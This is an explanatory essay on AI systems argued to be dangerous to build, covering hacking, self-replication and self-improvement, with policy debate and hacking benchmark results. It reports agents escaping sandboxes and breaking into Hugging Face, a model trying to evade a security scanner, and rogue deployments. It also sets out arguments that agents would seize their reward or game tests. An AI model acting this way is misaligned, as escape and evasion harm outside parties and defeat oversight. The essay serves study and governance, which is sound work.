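# AI systems considered dangerous to build: generalised hacking, self-replication and recursive self-improvement

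## How an AI system is built, and where it can do harm before release

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google spends months making one, during which hardly anyone outside the company can examine it. Lawmakers have mostly focused on what happens after the public can use the product. Some researchers, and lately some developers, argue that certain systems can harm outsiders before release, while the company is still training them, testing them or using them for its own work. They most often mean systems that can break into unfamiliar computer systems (generalised hacking), make working copies of themselves (self-replication), or design and build better AI systems with little or no human direction (recursive self-improvement).

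How much harm any of these systems could do before release depends on what the unfinished model can access and who is monitoring it while it works. Both change from one stage of development to the next.

### Training

Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of these examples, and whenever it makes an error, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting model is stored as a set of files full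 of numbers. A thief who copied those files onto enough rented computers would have the same model as the developer, without the developer's filters and monitoring.

During pretraining, the model has no tools and takes no actions, so it can affect almost nothing. Engineers mainly watch whether its errors are shrinking. The model is vulnerable, however, because people can tamper with its training data or steal its weights. In principle, the older models that now help write training data could do the same.

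That changes with reinforcement learning, the main technique of the next phase. Developers set the model tasks, score what it does, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A program can do the scoring for mathematics and code. Many of the tasks require an agent, which is a model with tools such as a browser, a memory and a command line that let it carry out many steps by itself. A coding agent with a bug to fix opens the relevant files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again.

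An agent has to take actions to learn how to act, so developers train it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a model in training that edits a PowerPoint file on an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. The virtual computer restricts what code can run and whether that code can affect the outside world.

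Sandboxes usually have openings because models need outside resources to do useful work. OpenAI switched off internet access for some tasks but still let models fetch software packages from a service on its own network, and that service had a limited internet connection. The company intended most agents to work in isolation from one another, but in a fraction of cases it let them delegate work to other agents and exchange messages. Automated monitors read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) in many of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, but they did not cover every test. In July 2026, agents under test got out through the package service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

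OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. It also trains without an internet connection and automatically halts a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the network, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This treats training itself as hazardous, whatever the company later does with the model.

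### Capability testing

Developers alternate between training and testing, and much of the testing looks for dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model can do that could cause severe harm, whether or not it tends to do them. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could give real help to a person with basic technical training who was trying to make a known chemical or biological weapon. This judgement is about ability, so it would hold even if the model refused every such request.

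To find the upper limit of a model's ability, testers have to remove safeguards that would hold it back. OpenAI disabled certain safeguards in its hacking tests for this reason. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Anthropic used one in a trial of how much its Mythos Preview model helped people with virology. Capability testing therefore gives the least restrained form of a model the tasks that call for the most dangerous behaviour. In ExploitGym, one of the hacking tests, an agent succeeds by attacking a piece of software until it can retrieve a hidden answer.

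Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. After July, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks the infrastructure around it. When the company added the standing instructions and surrounding software of its ChatGPT product, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The model is equally capable in both settings, so the drop reflects a change in propensity. Good behaviour in the finished product is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a test rig, and vice versa.

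These tests are supervised mostly by the developer's own staff and software. Outsiders take part by invitation. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tested the Claude models above for their ability to automate AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's assessment that the risk was low.

### Internal deployment and release

Developers' staff start using a new model well before the public does. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and that the company announced the model on 7 April. Even then, only a small set of cybersecurity partners received it. Anthropic did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit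 unknown software flaws by itself.

Definitions of internal deployment differ slightly, and the differences affect what a rule would cover. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Read strictly, "exclusively" leaves out a model that the company also sells, even if its staff use a version with fewer filters. Delaney and colleagues include that version. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead defines the term by the kind of work, and covers models that carry out privileged tasks inside the company. The most useful definition for outsiders is the broadest, which covers any use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, whether or not the company ever releases it.

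In training, the model had a bare virtual computer. As an assistant to the company's engineers, it may have privileged access to the training infrastructure, the company's code and security controls, the tests that check other models for safety, and even model weights. Delaney and colleagues expect this access to widen as companies automate more of their research, because a model needs code and computing power to run experiments.

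Supervision has tightened this year. OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment and automated monitoring, some of which checks the records only after the model has acted. The one substantial outside review is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against serious attempts to stop it. The terms were generous to the companies, which could redact what they had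 disclosed and withdraw silently. More recently, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

Outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally, and may know even less in future. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. Twenty people are too few for a reliable forecast, but their reasoning is easy to follow: a model that speeds up research is worth more to a company if its rivals do not have it.

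Release brings in customers and outside critics, and usually the heaviest safeguards. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sells a single model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in biology and hacking, while organisations must apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out a similar scheme, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at release. Until this summer, though, OpenAI did not apply the powerful safeguards of its public products to all of its internal tests.

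### Routes to harm

An unreleased model can harm people outside the company in four ways.

- It can act beyond its test environment and attack or disrupt other people's computers.
- Someone can steal it. The developer then loses control of the model altogether, and the thief can train its safety measures away.
- An employee or contractor can misuse it, perhaps in a version without filters, for a cyberattack or for work on a biological weapon.
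- It can corrupt the research it assists, for instance by spoiling the training data or the safety tests of the next model. The damage may then surface only in a later system, possibly one that the company does release.

Some of these routes are more specific to the period before release than others. Delaney and colleagues think that outside hackers would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. However, the internal model is likely to be more capable than anything on the market. Corrupted research is much more specific to internal use, because hardly any outside customers have access to a developer's training pipeline. It may also be hard to detect, and its effects could build up from one generation of models to the next.

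### Where the three kinds come from

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) was an early attempt to sort dangerous AI systems by when they become dangerous. It separates systems that become dangerous before deployment from those that become dangerous after it, and also sorts them by cause: a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own changes to itself. Recursive self-improvement falls under the last of these causes, before deployment. A "seed" AI that improves itself may come to pursue its own goals before anyone has put it to use.

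The line between before and after deployment was never firm, and Yampolskiy called it "very blurry" for self-improving systems. In one of his examples, researchers keep an unsafe system in a laboratory for testing, with no intention of deploying it, and hackers or activists help it escape. Yampolskiy classes this as a danger after deployment, although the company would not consider the system deployed. Today it would count as a typical harm of the development stage.

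The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles from a conference that the advocacy group organised in California. Under Principle 22, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their "quality or quantity" should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The wording suggests that self-improvement and self-replication are grouped because one increases quality, the other increases quantity, and either could outgrow controls that were adequate when it began. The principle does not call for a ban, and it covers only systems "designed to" do these things, so its wording would exclude a general-purpose model that acquired the ability as a by-product of learning to program. The principles have 5,720 signatures, and *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles*, a 2023 resolution of the California Legislature, recites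 them.

Hacking joined the list later than self-replication and recursive self-improvement. In Yampolskiy's grid, it is the work of cyber weapons and criminal programs that people build for the purpose. The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar list concerns attacks on AI systems, and how to keep them from "getting hacked". Cyberattacks then appeared in the "red line" statements of 2024 and 2025, which proposed absolute limits on AI. By 2026, general-purpose models could hack simply because they were very good with software. Hacking does not multiply by itself, as the other two might, but it belongs with them because a system could use it to escape its sandbox and to gain the computers it needs to run copies of itself. Campaigning writers now treat the dangers as features of a single model. A 2026 opinion piece at Common Dreams moves from Mythos Preview's hacking to Anthropic's plan to use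 that model to build the next one, and presents the plan as more frightening.

Some people call systems of these kinds "intrinsically dangerous", a phrase used in argument that does not name an agreed technical category. Similar wording appears in essays such as *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, which warns of powerful systems that are "intrinsically difficult to control". Yampolskiy uses "dangerous by design" differently, to describe systems built to do harm. Risk assessors tend to consider the conditions under which a system could cause harm. For Delaney and colleagues, serious harm requires means, motive and opportunity together, and opportunity depends on the permissions, monitoring and security around the model. Calling a system intrinsically dangerous is in effect a claim that it would not be safe enough under any conditions a developer could realistically provide, and testing the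 model alone cannot settle that claim.

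## The argument that some systems are too dangerous to build

People who want controls on the development stage, meaning everything a company does with a model before public release, usually argue along these lines:

1. A trained system can act outside its developer's control, or a thief can copy it, before the developer releases it.
2. The harm can fall on people who have nothing to do with the developer.
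3. Tests may come too late, miss the danger or themselves create it.
4. Nobody can undo some of the harm.
5. So control must begin before training or during it.

The argument supports controls that begin early, but a ban needs the further claim that no safeguard would be enough. Securing a model's weights and monitoring its training run are both early controls that still let the developer build the model.

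### Harm before release

In January 2025 METR, the evaluation group that later reviewed the companies' internal models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It was partly a criticism of METR's own earlier work, which, like the safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had concentrated on testing models shortly before public release. Such tests do little to prevent theft of the model, and they come too late to prevent earlier misuse by an employee or misbehaviour by an agent in training.

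Jeremy Howard, who co-wrote an influential early paper on training language models, rejects the first premise. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that a model takes in numbers and returns other numbers, and affects nothing until somebody connects it to something. He concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

A year later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard illustrated the point by printing the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 model, a row of small decimals. But he accepted that connecting a model's inputs and outputs to outside systems during training counts as deployment and can cause harm. He therefore wanted the law to cover deployment, including deployment inside the company, with no extra rule for training.

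That exception now covers a great deal, because agents use tools during training and sandboxes can fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that got around a sandbox during an internal evaluation. So for systems that act, Howard and METR disagree mainly about what to call the activity.

Theft is harder to fit into Howard's scheme, because rules about how the developer uses a model do not bind someone who has stolen the weights. Howard expects people to obtain weights through blackmail and bribery. The first premise is still sound, but for a model that has just finished pretraining it depends almost entirely on the risk of theft.

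### Why product safety is a poor guide

Many AI proposals follow the same pattern of building a product, testing it, and then either releasing it or sending it back. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), Rick Korzekwa explains this pattern with the example of a faulty brake line, which hardly matters to the public until the car is on the road. METR adds the examples of choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. In all these cases the main risk is to the person who uses the product, so testing it before sale is early enough.

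A powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still on the developer's own computers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a public product goes wrong, complaints often push the company to fix it. The company faces no such pressure over a model that only its staff can see.

The second premise is a good argument for security and inspections, but a much weaker one for prohibition. METR's own comparisons are with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology. Society demands strict security in both fields long before anyone deploys anything, and the work continues.

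Another option is to rely on liability, where people get in trouble for the harm they do. Howard says most regulation works this way. Liability might be enough if an escaped agent took another company's servers offline for a day, but not if the damage were more than the developer could pay for, or if nobody could trace it to the developer.

Neither critic wants to abolish product-style testing. Korzekwa thinks it could be part of a good system, and METR calls it probably necessary.

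### What tests miss

The complaint that tests come too late is the easiest part of the third premise to answer, because developers can test earlier. METR asks them to test before widespread internal use at the latest. A legal duty to test before release would still miss models that companies never release. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to keep their strongest models to themselves and sell only cheaper ones derived from them.

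Early tests help only if they find the danger. Korzekwa retells a story from research on simulated evolution, in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His program measured each mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying rates began to climb again because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying whenever those inputs appeared. This behaviour evolved without intelligence or any intention to deceive, because the program spared any mutant that passed the test.

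Any test of ability can also miss something a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on extreme risks from AI, concluded in a December 2024 report that evaluations help establish lower bounds on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a test server can hack, but one that fails might have succeeded with different tools.

David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, uses failures like these to argue for earlier regulation in *Why we should regulate AI before development*. Microsoft's Bing chatbot made threats after its launch. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training, for as little as $200. Adding tools to a model can also bring out abilities it had not shown before.

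These examples involve products that were already public, so they support the claim that tests miss things but are weak evidence of danger during development. Janků has a better example of that danger. Suppose a company builds a dangerous model, by accident or to study it, discovers the danger in its own tests and decides not to release it. Under rules about release, that is a success, but the model still exists, and somebody could steal it or deploy it by mistake.

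Janků adds that competition tempts companies to cut corners, and that agents which keep learning after deployment may no longer match what testers measured. He wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to develop, require safety guarantees before development starts, and cooperate internationally so that companies feel less pressure to race.

Of these, the guarantees would be the hardest to provide. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* notes that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do, and warns that by the time people understand a system properly, it may be too late to intervene. Nobody can honestly guarantee a model's safety in advance without being able to predict its abilities, so Janků's requirement would amount to a ban until such predictions became possible.

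OpenAI instead expects tests to be imperfect and keeps monitoring its models in use. During limited internal use, its long-running model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole piece of work instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of this behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity.

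This is probably the best objection to the third premise, because it rests on the claim that tests are flawed but still useful. However, the replay covered only kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about. The method also depends on early failures being mild enough to learn from.

### Agents that nobody can safely test

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that this method would fail for "long-term planning agents" (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024). These are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those expected to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible over a long time.

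People control the agent's reward and can withhold it. A very capable agent might therefore get more reward by seizing control of it than by doing what people want, and the agent would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking control back.

Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, drawing on an earlier paper. He assumes an agent that

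- forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do;
- acts rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when it is worth the cost;
- does not rule out in advance that interfering with its reward signal would pay;
- can experiment with that signal without great expense.

Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably attempt a takeover if one were possible. After taking over, it would keep using more energy to protect its reward, because the chance of somebody interrupting the reward never falls to zero and more energy could always reduce that chance a little further.

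A developer could test whether a particular agent would try to escape by giving it a real opportunity, but then it might succeed. The developer could instead stage a false opportunity, which would expose an agent that fell for it. But an agent that recognised the test would have every reason to behave well until it was deployed, so good behaviour in a staged test does not show that an agent is safe.

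Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that staged tests might work for years, and be written up in hundreds of papers, before failing on the first agent able to recognise them as tests. The earlier successes would not be evidence about how that agent behaves. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to make them.

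The dilemma is strongest for an agent that conceals its aims perfectly, which today's agents do not do. OpenAI reports, for example, that its long-running model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around a security scanner. So some agents fall between those that testers can fool and those that testers cannot read at all. Cohen could reply that this kind of reassurance stops applying without warning. He would be right that the example proves nothing about much stronger agents, but developers do not jump straight from a harmless agent to an unstoppable one, and they may learn something on the way.

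Not every agent has an incentive to take over. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen described his design for an agent that operates in a sealed room and maximises only its reward within the current episode. Anyone who wants to leave has to press a button that ends the episode before the door opens, so nothing the agent causes outside can increase its reward. He admitted that businesses would find this inconvenient. He would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, and he thinks that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent".

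A ban would therefore stop some harmless systems, and Cohen accepts this because nobody yet knows how to tell them apart from dangerous ones. People who reject his proposal may agree with nearly all of his reasoning and still think that supporters of a ban should have to prove that a system is dangerous.

### Harm that nobody can undo

METR argues in a footnote that training a model is harder to reverse than releasing it. If a company takes a model off its public service, customers can no longer misuse it there. If employees stop using the model, the risks from their use end too. But if the company stops training a model, the weights it has already produced are still on its computers, and somebody can still steal them.

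This is true of models that companies sell as an online service, but not of models whose weights a company has published, since it can never recall all the copies. The footnote also leaves out the obvious remedy of deleting the file. Deletion works until someone else has a copy, though a company will be reluctant to destroy something so expensive. Theft is the irreversible event, so METR's point is a better reason to secure a laboratory before training than to cancel the training.

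Loss of control would be worse. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2024 that more capable and autonomous AI could lead to "an irreversible loss of human control". If that is realistic, learning from mistakes is a poor plan, because there may be no second attempt.

Howard makes the same kind of argument against regulation. Bad policies can take decades to undo when somebody profits from them, and he thinks strict control of AI development could be impossible to reverse. If both sides carry a risk of irreversibility, that risk alone cannot decide between them. The choice also depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, which the fourth premise does not cover.

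### Howard's case against controlling development

Howard's 2023 essay, whose larger objection is about power, began as a critical review of the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them.

Any general-purpose tool can be misused, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor liken a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. According to Howard, a regulator who insists on a safe model can therefore only deny people access to the model itself. The public then gets a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while the company's insiders keep the full version.

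Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, those insiders will have an enormous advantage, and they can use the full model to build the next one faster. He expects anyone else who wants power to try to steal the weights, spend about $100 million training a rival, or get a job at the company or the government department that makes the decisions. Whoever ends up with the technology could be stronger than any state, and Howard believes that such gaps in power have historically led to violence.

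He also doubts the controls would work. People could train a model together over the internet on ordinary gaming hardware, much as volunteers have lent their computers to scientific projects. To prevent that, governments would have to monitor personal computers.

Howard would instead regulate high-risk uses and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would also protect that infrastructure, such as machines that print DNA, and support openly published models so that the many people who want to defend society have the same tools as the few who want to attack it.

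Later developments have weakened parts of this argument. Howard wrote that "we have time", and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. By the summer of 2026, an unreleased general-purpose model at OpenAI had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The comparison with pens has also become weaker, because AI systems, unlike pens, can look for ways to escape containment.

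*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the product built around it or the setting in which people use it, and that a blanket rule against either kind is unhelpful. Securing weights against theft, for instance, has to happen at the level of the model.

The argument about power is the most serious part of Howard's case, but it applies to some controls more than others. A licensing system lets a few companies build what everyone else may not, whereas the ban that Cohen and colleagues propose applies to everyone, so no insiders would have a secret full version. A ban is harder to enforce, though, because it has to stop everybody. Power can also become concentrated without regulation. METR worries about a few employees secretly deciding how to use a very powerful model, and a company can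 bring that about simply by not releasing the model.

Openness works best where defenders gain at least as much as attackers. That may well be true of software flaws, which the owner can patch once somebody finds them. The case for openness is less convincing for a weapon that nobody can defend against.

### Drawing the line

Suppose that one accepts all four premises. It is still unclear what to restrict, or when.

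METR calls for forecasts of a model's future capabilities, better security and monitoring, and public disclosure. It also says companies should avoid developing models that their safeguards cannot handle. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that if rapid self-improvement to catastrophic abilities becomes possible, security should be strong enough to stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical software. OpenAI proposes safety cases, a form of structured documentation, for training runs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

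A ban needs a threshold that somebody can check before the system exists. Cohen and colleagues propose basing it on the resources used in training, which in practice mostly means computation. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

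Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, objects that a limit on training does not count the computation agents do while working, which gives modern agents much of their reasoning ability. He would limit how many actions an agent may take without a human. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions are very low in risk, the agent may take T. The number of actions is easier to observe than danger itself, but the limit applies to how a system is used, so someone who stole the system would ignore it. Each extension also assumes that one more action will not cause a disaster.

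Slowing American companies risks giving China an advantage, as Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes. If so, a country that stops alone may change who builds the dangerous system without preventing it from being built. To address this, Cohen proposes in the Center for AI Policy interview restricting other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or signing treaties with them and verifying compliance.

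### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

When people call a system intrinsically dangerous, they may mean that it can do great harm, that it tends to do harm, or that building it is hazardous. A system can be dangerous in one of these senses without being dangerous in the others.

A highly skilled hacking model on a machine with no network connection has a dangerous capability, but may have no tendency to attack anything. A 2022 essay, *Where are the red lines for AI?*, argues that such a system should still count as dangerous, just as dynamite does when there is no lit match nearby, because somebody could connect it without changing the system. A commenter objected that dynamite is explosive from the start, whereas a learning system becomes dangerous through long interaction with the outside world. The comparison still seems fair for a model that has already learned to hack. However, people make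 dynamite despite the danger, and store it carefully. The disconnected model would likewise need strong physical security, and whether anyone should build it depends on whether its owners will keep it disconnected, given that it would be far more useful online.

A weak program that copies itself is almost the opposite, because it will certainly copy even if it has no other skill. In November 1988 somebody released the Morris worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The worm had no high-level decision-making, but within 24 hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to an FBI account that Korzekwa quotes. Ofria's digital organisms also copied themselves, but they ran inside a research simulation and did nothing worse than spoil an experiment. A tendency to copy is dangerous when the program can run on other people's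 machines, so a sandbox may be an adequate safeguard for a program too weak to break out.

In the last case, an AI system does research on improving itself, and a human approves every change. The current version may be neither very capable nor badly behaved. Any intrinsic danger would come from the process, which keeps producing systems that nobody has examined before. Approving each change helps, but OpenAI found with its long-running model that every step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something no one would have approved. The reviewer could compare the latest version with the original as well as with the previous one, and go back to an earlier version if something looked wrong. If the reviewer understands the changes and has time to make these comparisons, the research system may be the easiest of the three to control.

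## Generalised hacking: AI that can break into unfamiliar computer systems

Generalised hacking is an AI model's ability to find and use weaknesses in computer systems it was not specifically prepared for. A weakness, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software or its setup that lets an outsider do things the owner never intended. An exploit is a program or series of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, and no fix for it exists.

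Older tools do parts of this job. A vulnerability scanner checks a system against a catalogue of known flaws, so it misses any that aren't listed. A fixed exploit works on one flaw in certain versions of a program, and stops working once the owner installs the patch. An AI assistant can write code for a human hacker, but the human still chooses the approach and notices when it has failed. A model capable of generalised hacking needs only a goal. It studies the system, looks for a way in, and tries another approach if the first fails.

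*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) calls a model "cyber-capable" if, working as an agent, it can discover flaws, exploit them and move from one machine to another, regardless of intent. The review also cites an experiment that tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on a set of critical flaws that were already public. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when it had the published description of each flaw but only 7% when it did not, so it could hardly hack on its own.

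OpenAI's top rating for hacking, "Critical", requires much greater ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical.

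### The phases of an intrusion

An intruder normally learns about the target, gains a foothold, obtains further privileges, moves on to other machines, and then carries out the purpose of the intrusion, such as copying data. The intruder has to avoid detection throughout. Something can go wrong in every phase, so a long intrusion takes planning and patience as well as technical knowledge. Most tests cover only some of these phases, so a model with an excellent score may still be unable to complete a real intrusion.

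### Where the ability comes from

Much of an AI system's general hacking ability seems to come from learning to program. Someone writing an exploit reads unfamiliar code, guesses how it will behave, runs it and guesses again, much as a programmer does when fixing a bug. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains that exploitation requires precise reasoning about what a program does as it runs, and steady progress over a long task. Reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks rewards both of these skills.

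Persistence makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues gave two Anthropic models up to six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Claude Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and in the records it often labelled a flaw unusable early on and stopped.

Hacking and programming have also improved at a similar pace. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. It read METR's results as showing a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. These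 similar rates are what one would expect if the same underlying skill were driving both trends, though they could be a coincidence.

Training or tuning a model for security work probably makes it somewhat better at hacking. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI made for authorised security work, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, against 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The scores do not separate greater skill from greater willingness to attempt the tasks.

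The comparisons in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* suggest that there is some room to build a strong coding model that cannot hack. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on DeepSWE, a software engineering test (73.7% and 74.1%), but Opus 5 scored far lower on SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out a program's logic without seeing its source code (12.5% and 88.0%). Refusals, which count as failures, may explain some of that gap. However, Opus 5 still scored 70% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, so it has substantial hacking ability.

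A developer could also leave security material out of the training data, but the model would then probably be worse at noticing insecure code, including its own, and customers would dislike that. So it seems feasible to make a good coding model somewhat worse at hacking, but I don't expect anyone to remove the ability altogether.

Building a product that refuses to hack is much easier. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's usual safety filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of tasks, and the agent made no progress in the rest. But the filters don't restrain a stolen copy of the model, or one whose testers have switched them off.

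### What the tests measure

*CyberGym* (2025) is a collection of 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. An agent receives the code and a written description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. This is closer to reproducing a bug report than to breaking into a system. In June 2025, the best systems triggered about 20% of the flaws. A year later, according to Machine Heart, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

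Those figures are not strictly comparable. As Tech Jack Solutions points out, the original paper used a sample of 300 flaws for its main results, while Anthropic ran an earlier Mythos model on all 1,507. The improvement is still far too large to be explained by this difference. The test also no longer separates the best models well.

ExploitGym, from May 2026, tests the step after the one CyberGym tests. The agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an attack that runs code without permission. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. When an agent retrieves the hidden answer, an AI judge checks whether it used the assigned flaw.

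With a two-hour limit and standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attacks with the defences on, most failed, and the totals fell to 45 for Mythos Preview and 21 for GPT-5.5.

For generalised hacking, the runs the judge rejected are more interesting than the official scores. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden answer 226 times and GPT-5.5 210 times, but in many cases they used a flaw other than the one assigned. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby, but occasionally it decided that the assigned flaw would not work and looked for a completely different way in. Wang and colleagues had good reason to exclude these cases, because they wanted to compare models on the same flaws, and an agent might already know about an old bug. Still, an agent that finds its own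 flaw does more of what the definition describes than one that uses the flaw it was given.

By autumn the scores were much higher. The table below compares GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, with GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, because several groups tested both. The first three rows come from OpenAI. The fourth comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that tested the models with OpenAI, and the last comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

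| Test | Target | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Known flaws in real software | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | Known flaws in real software | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber | Current software and hardware, nothing planted | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Zero Energy | Simulated company network, no planted route | No successes | All 11 completed runs |

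The ExploitGym figures are not comparable with those from May. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in the original paper and 25.95% in June, so how a company runs the test greatly affects the score.

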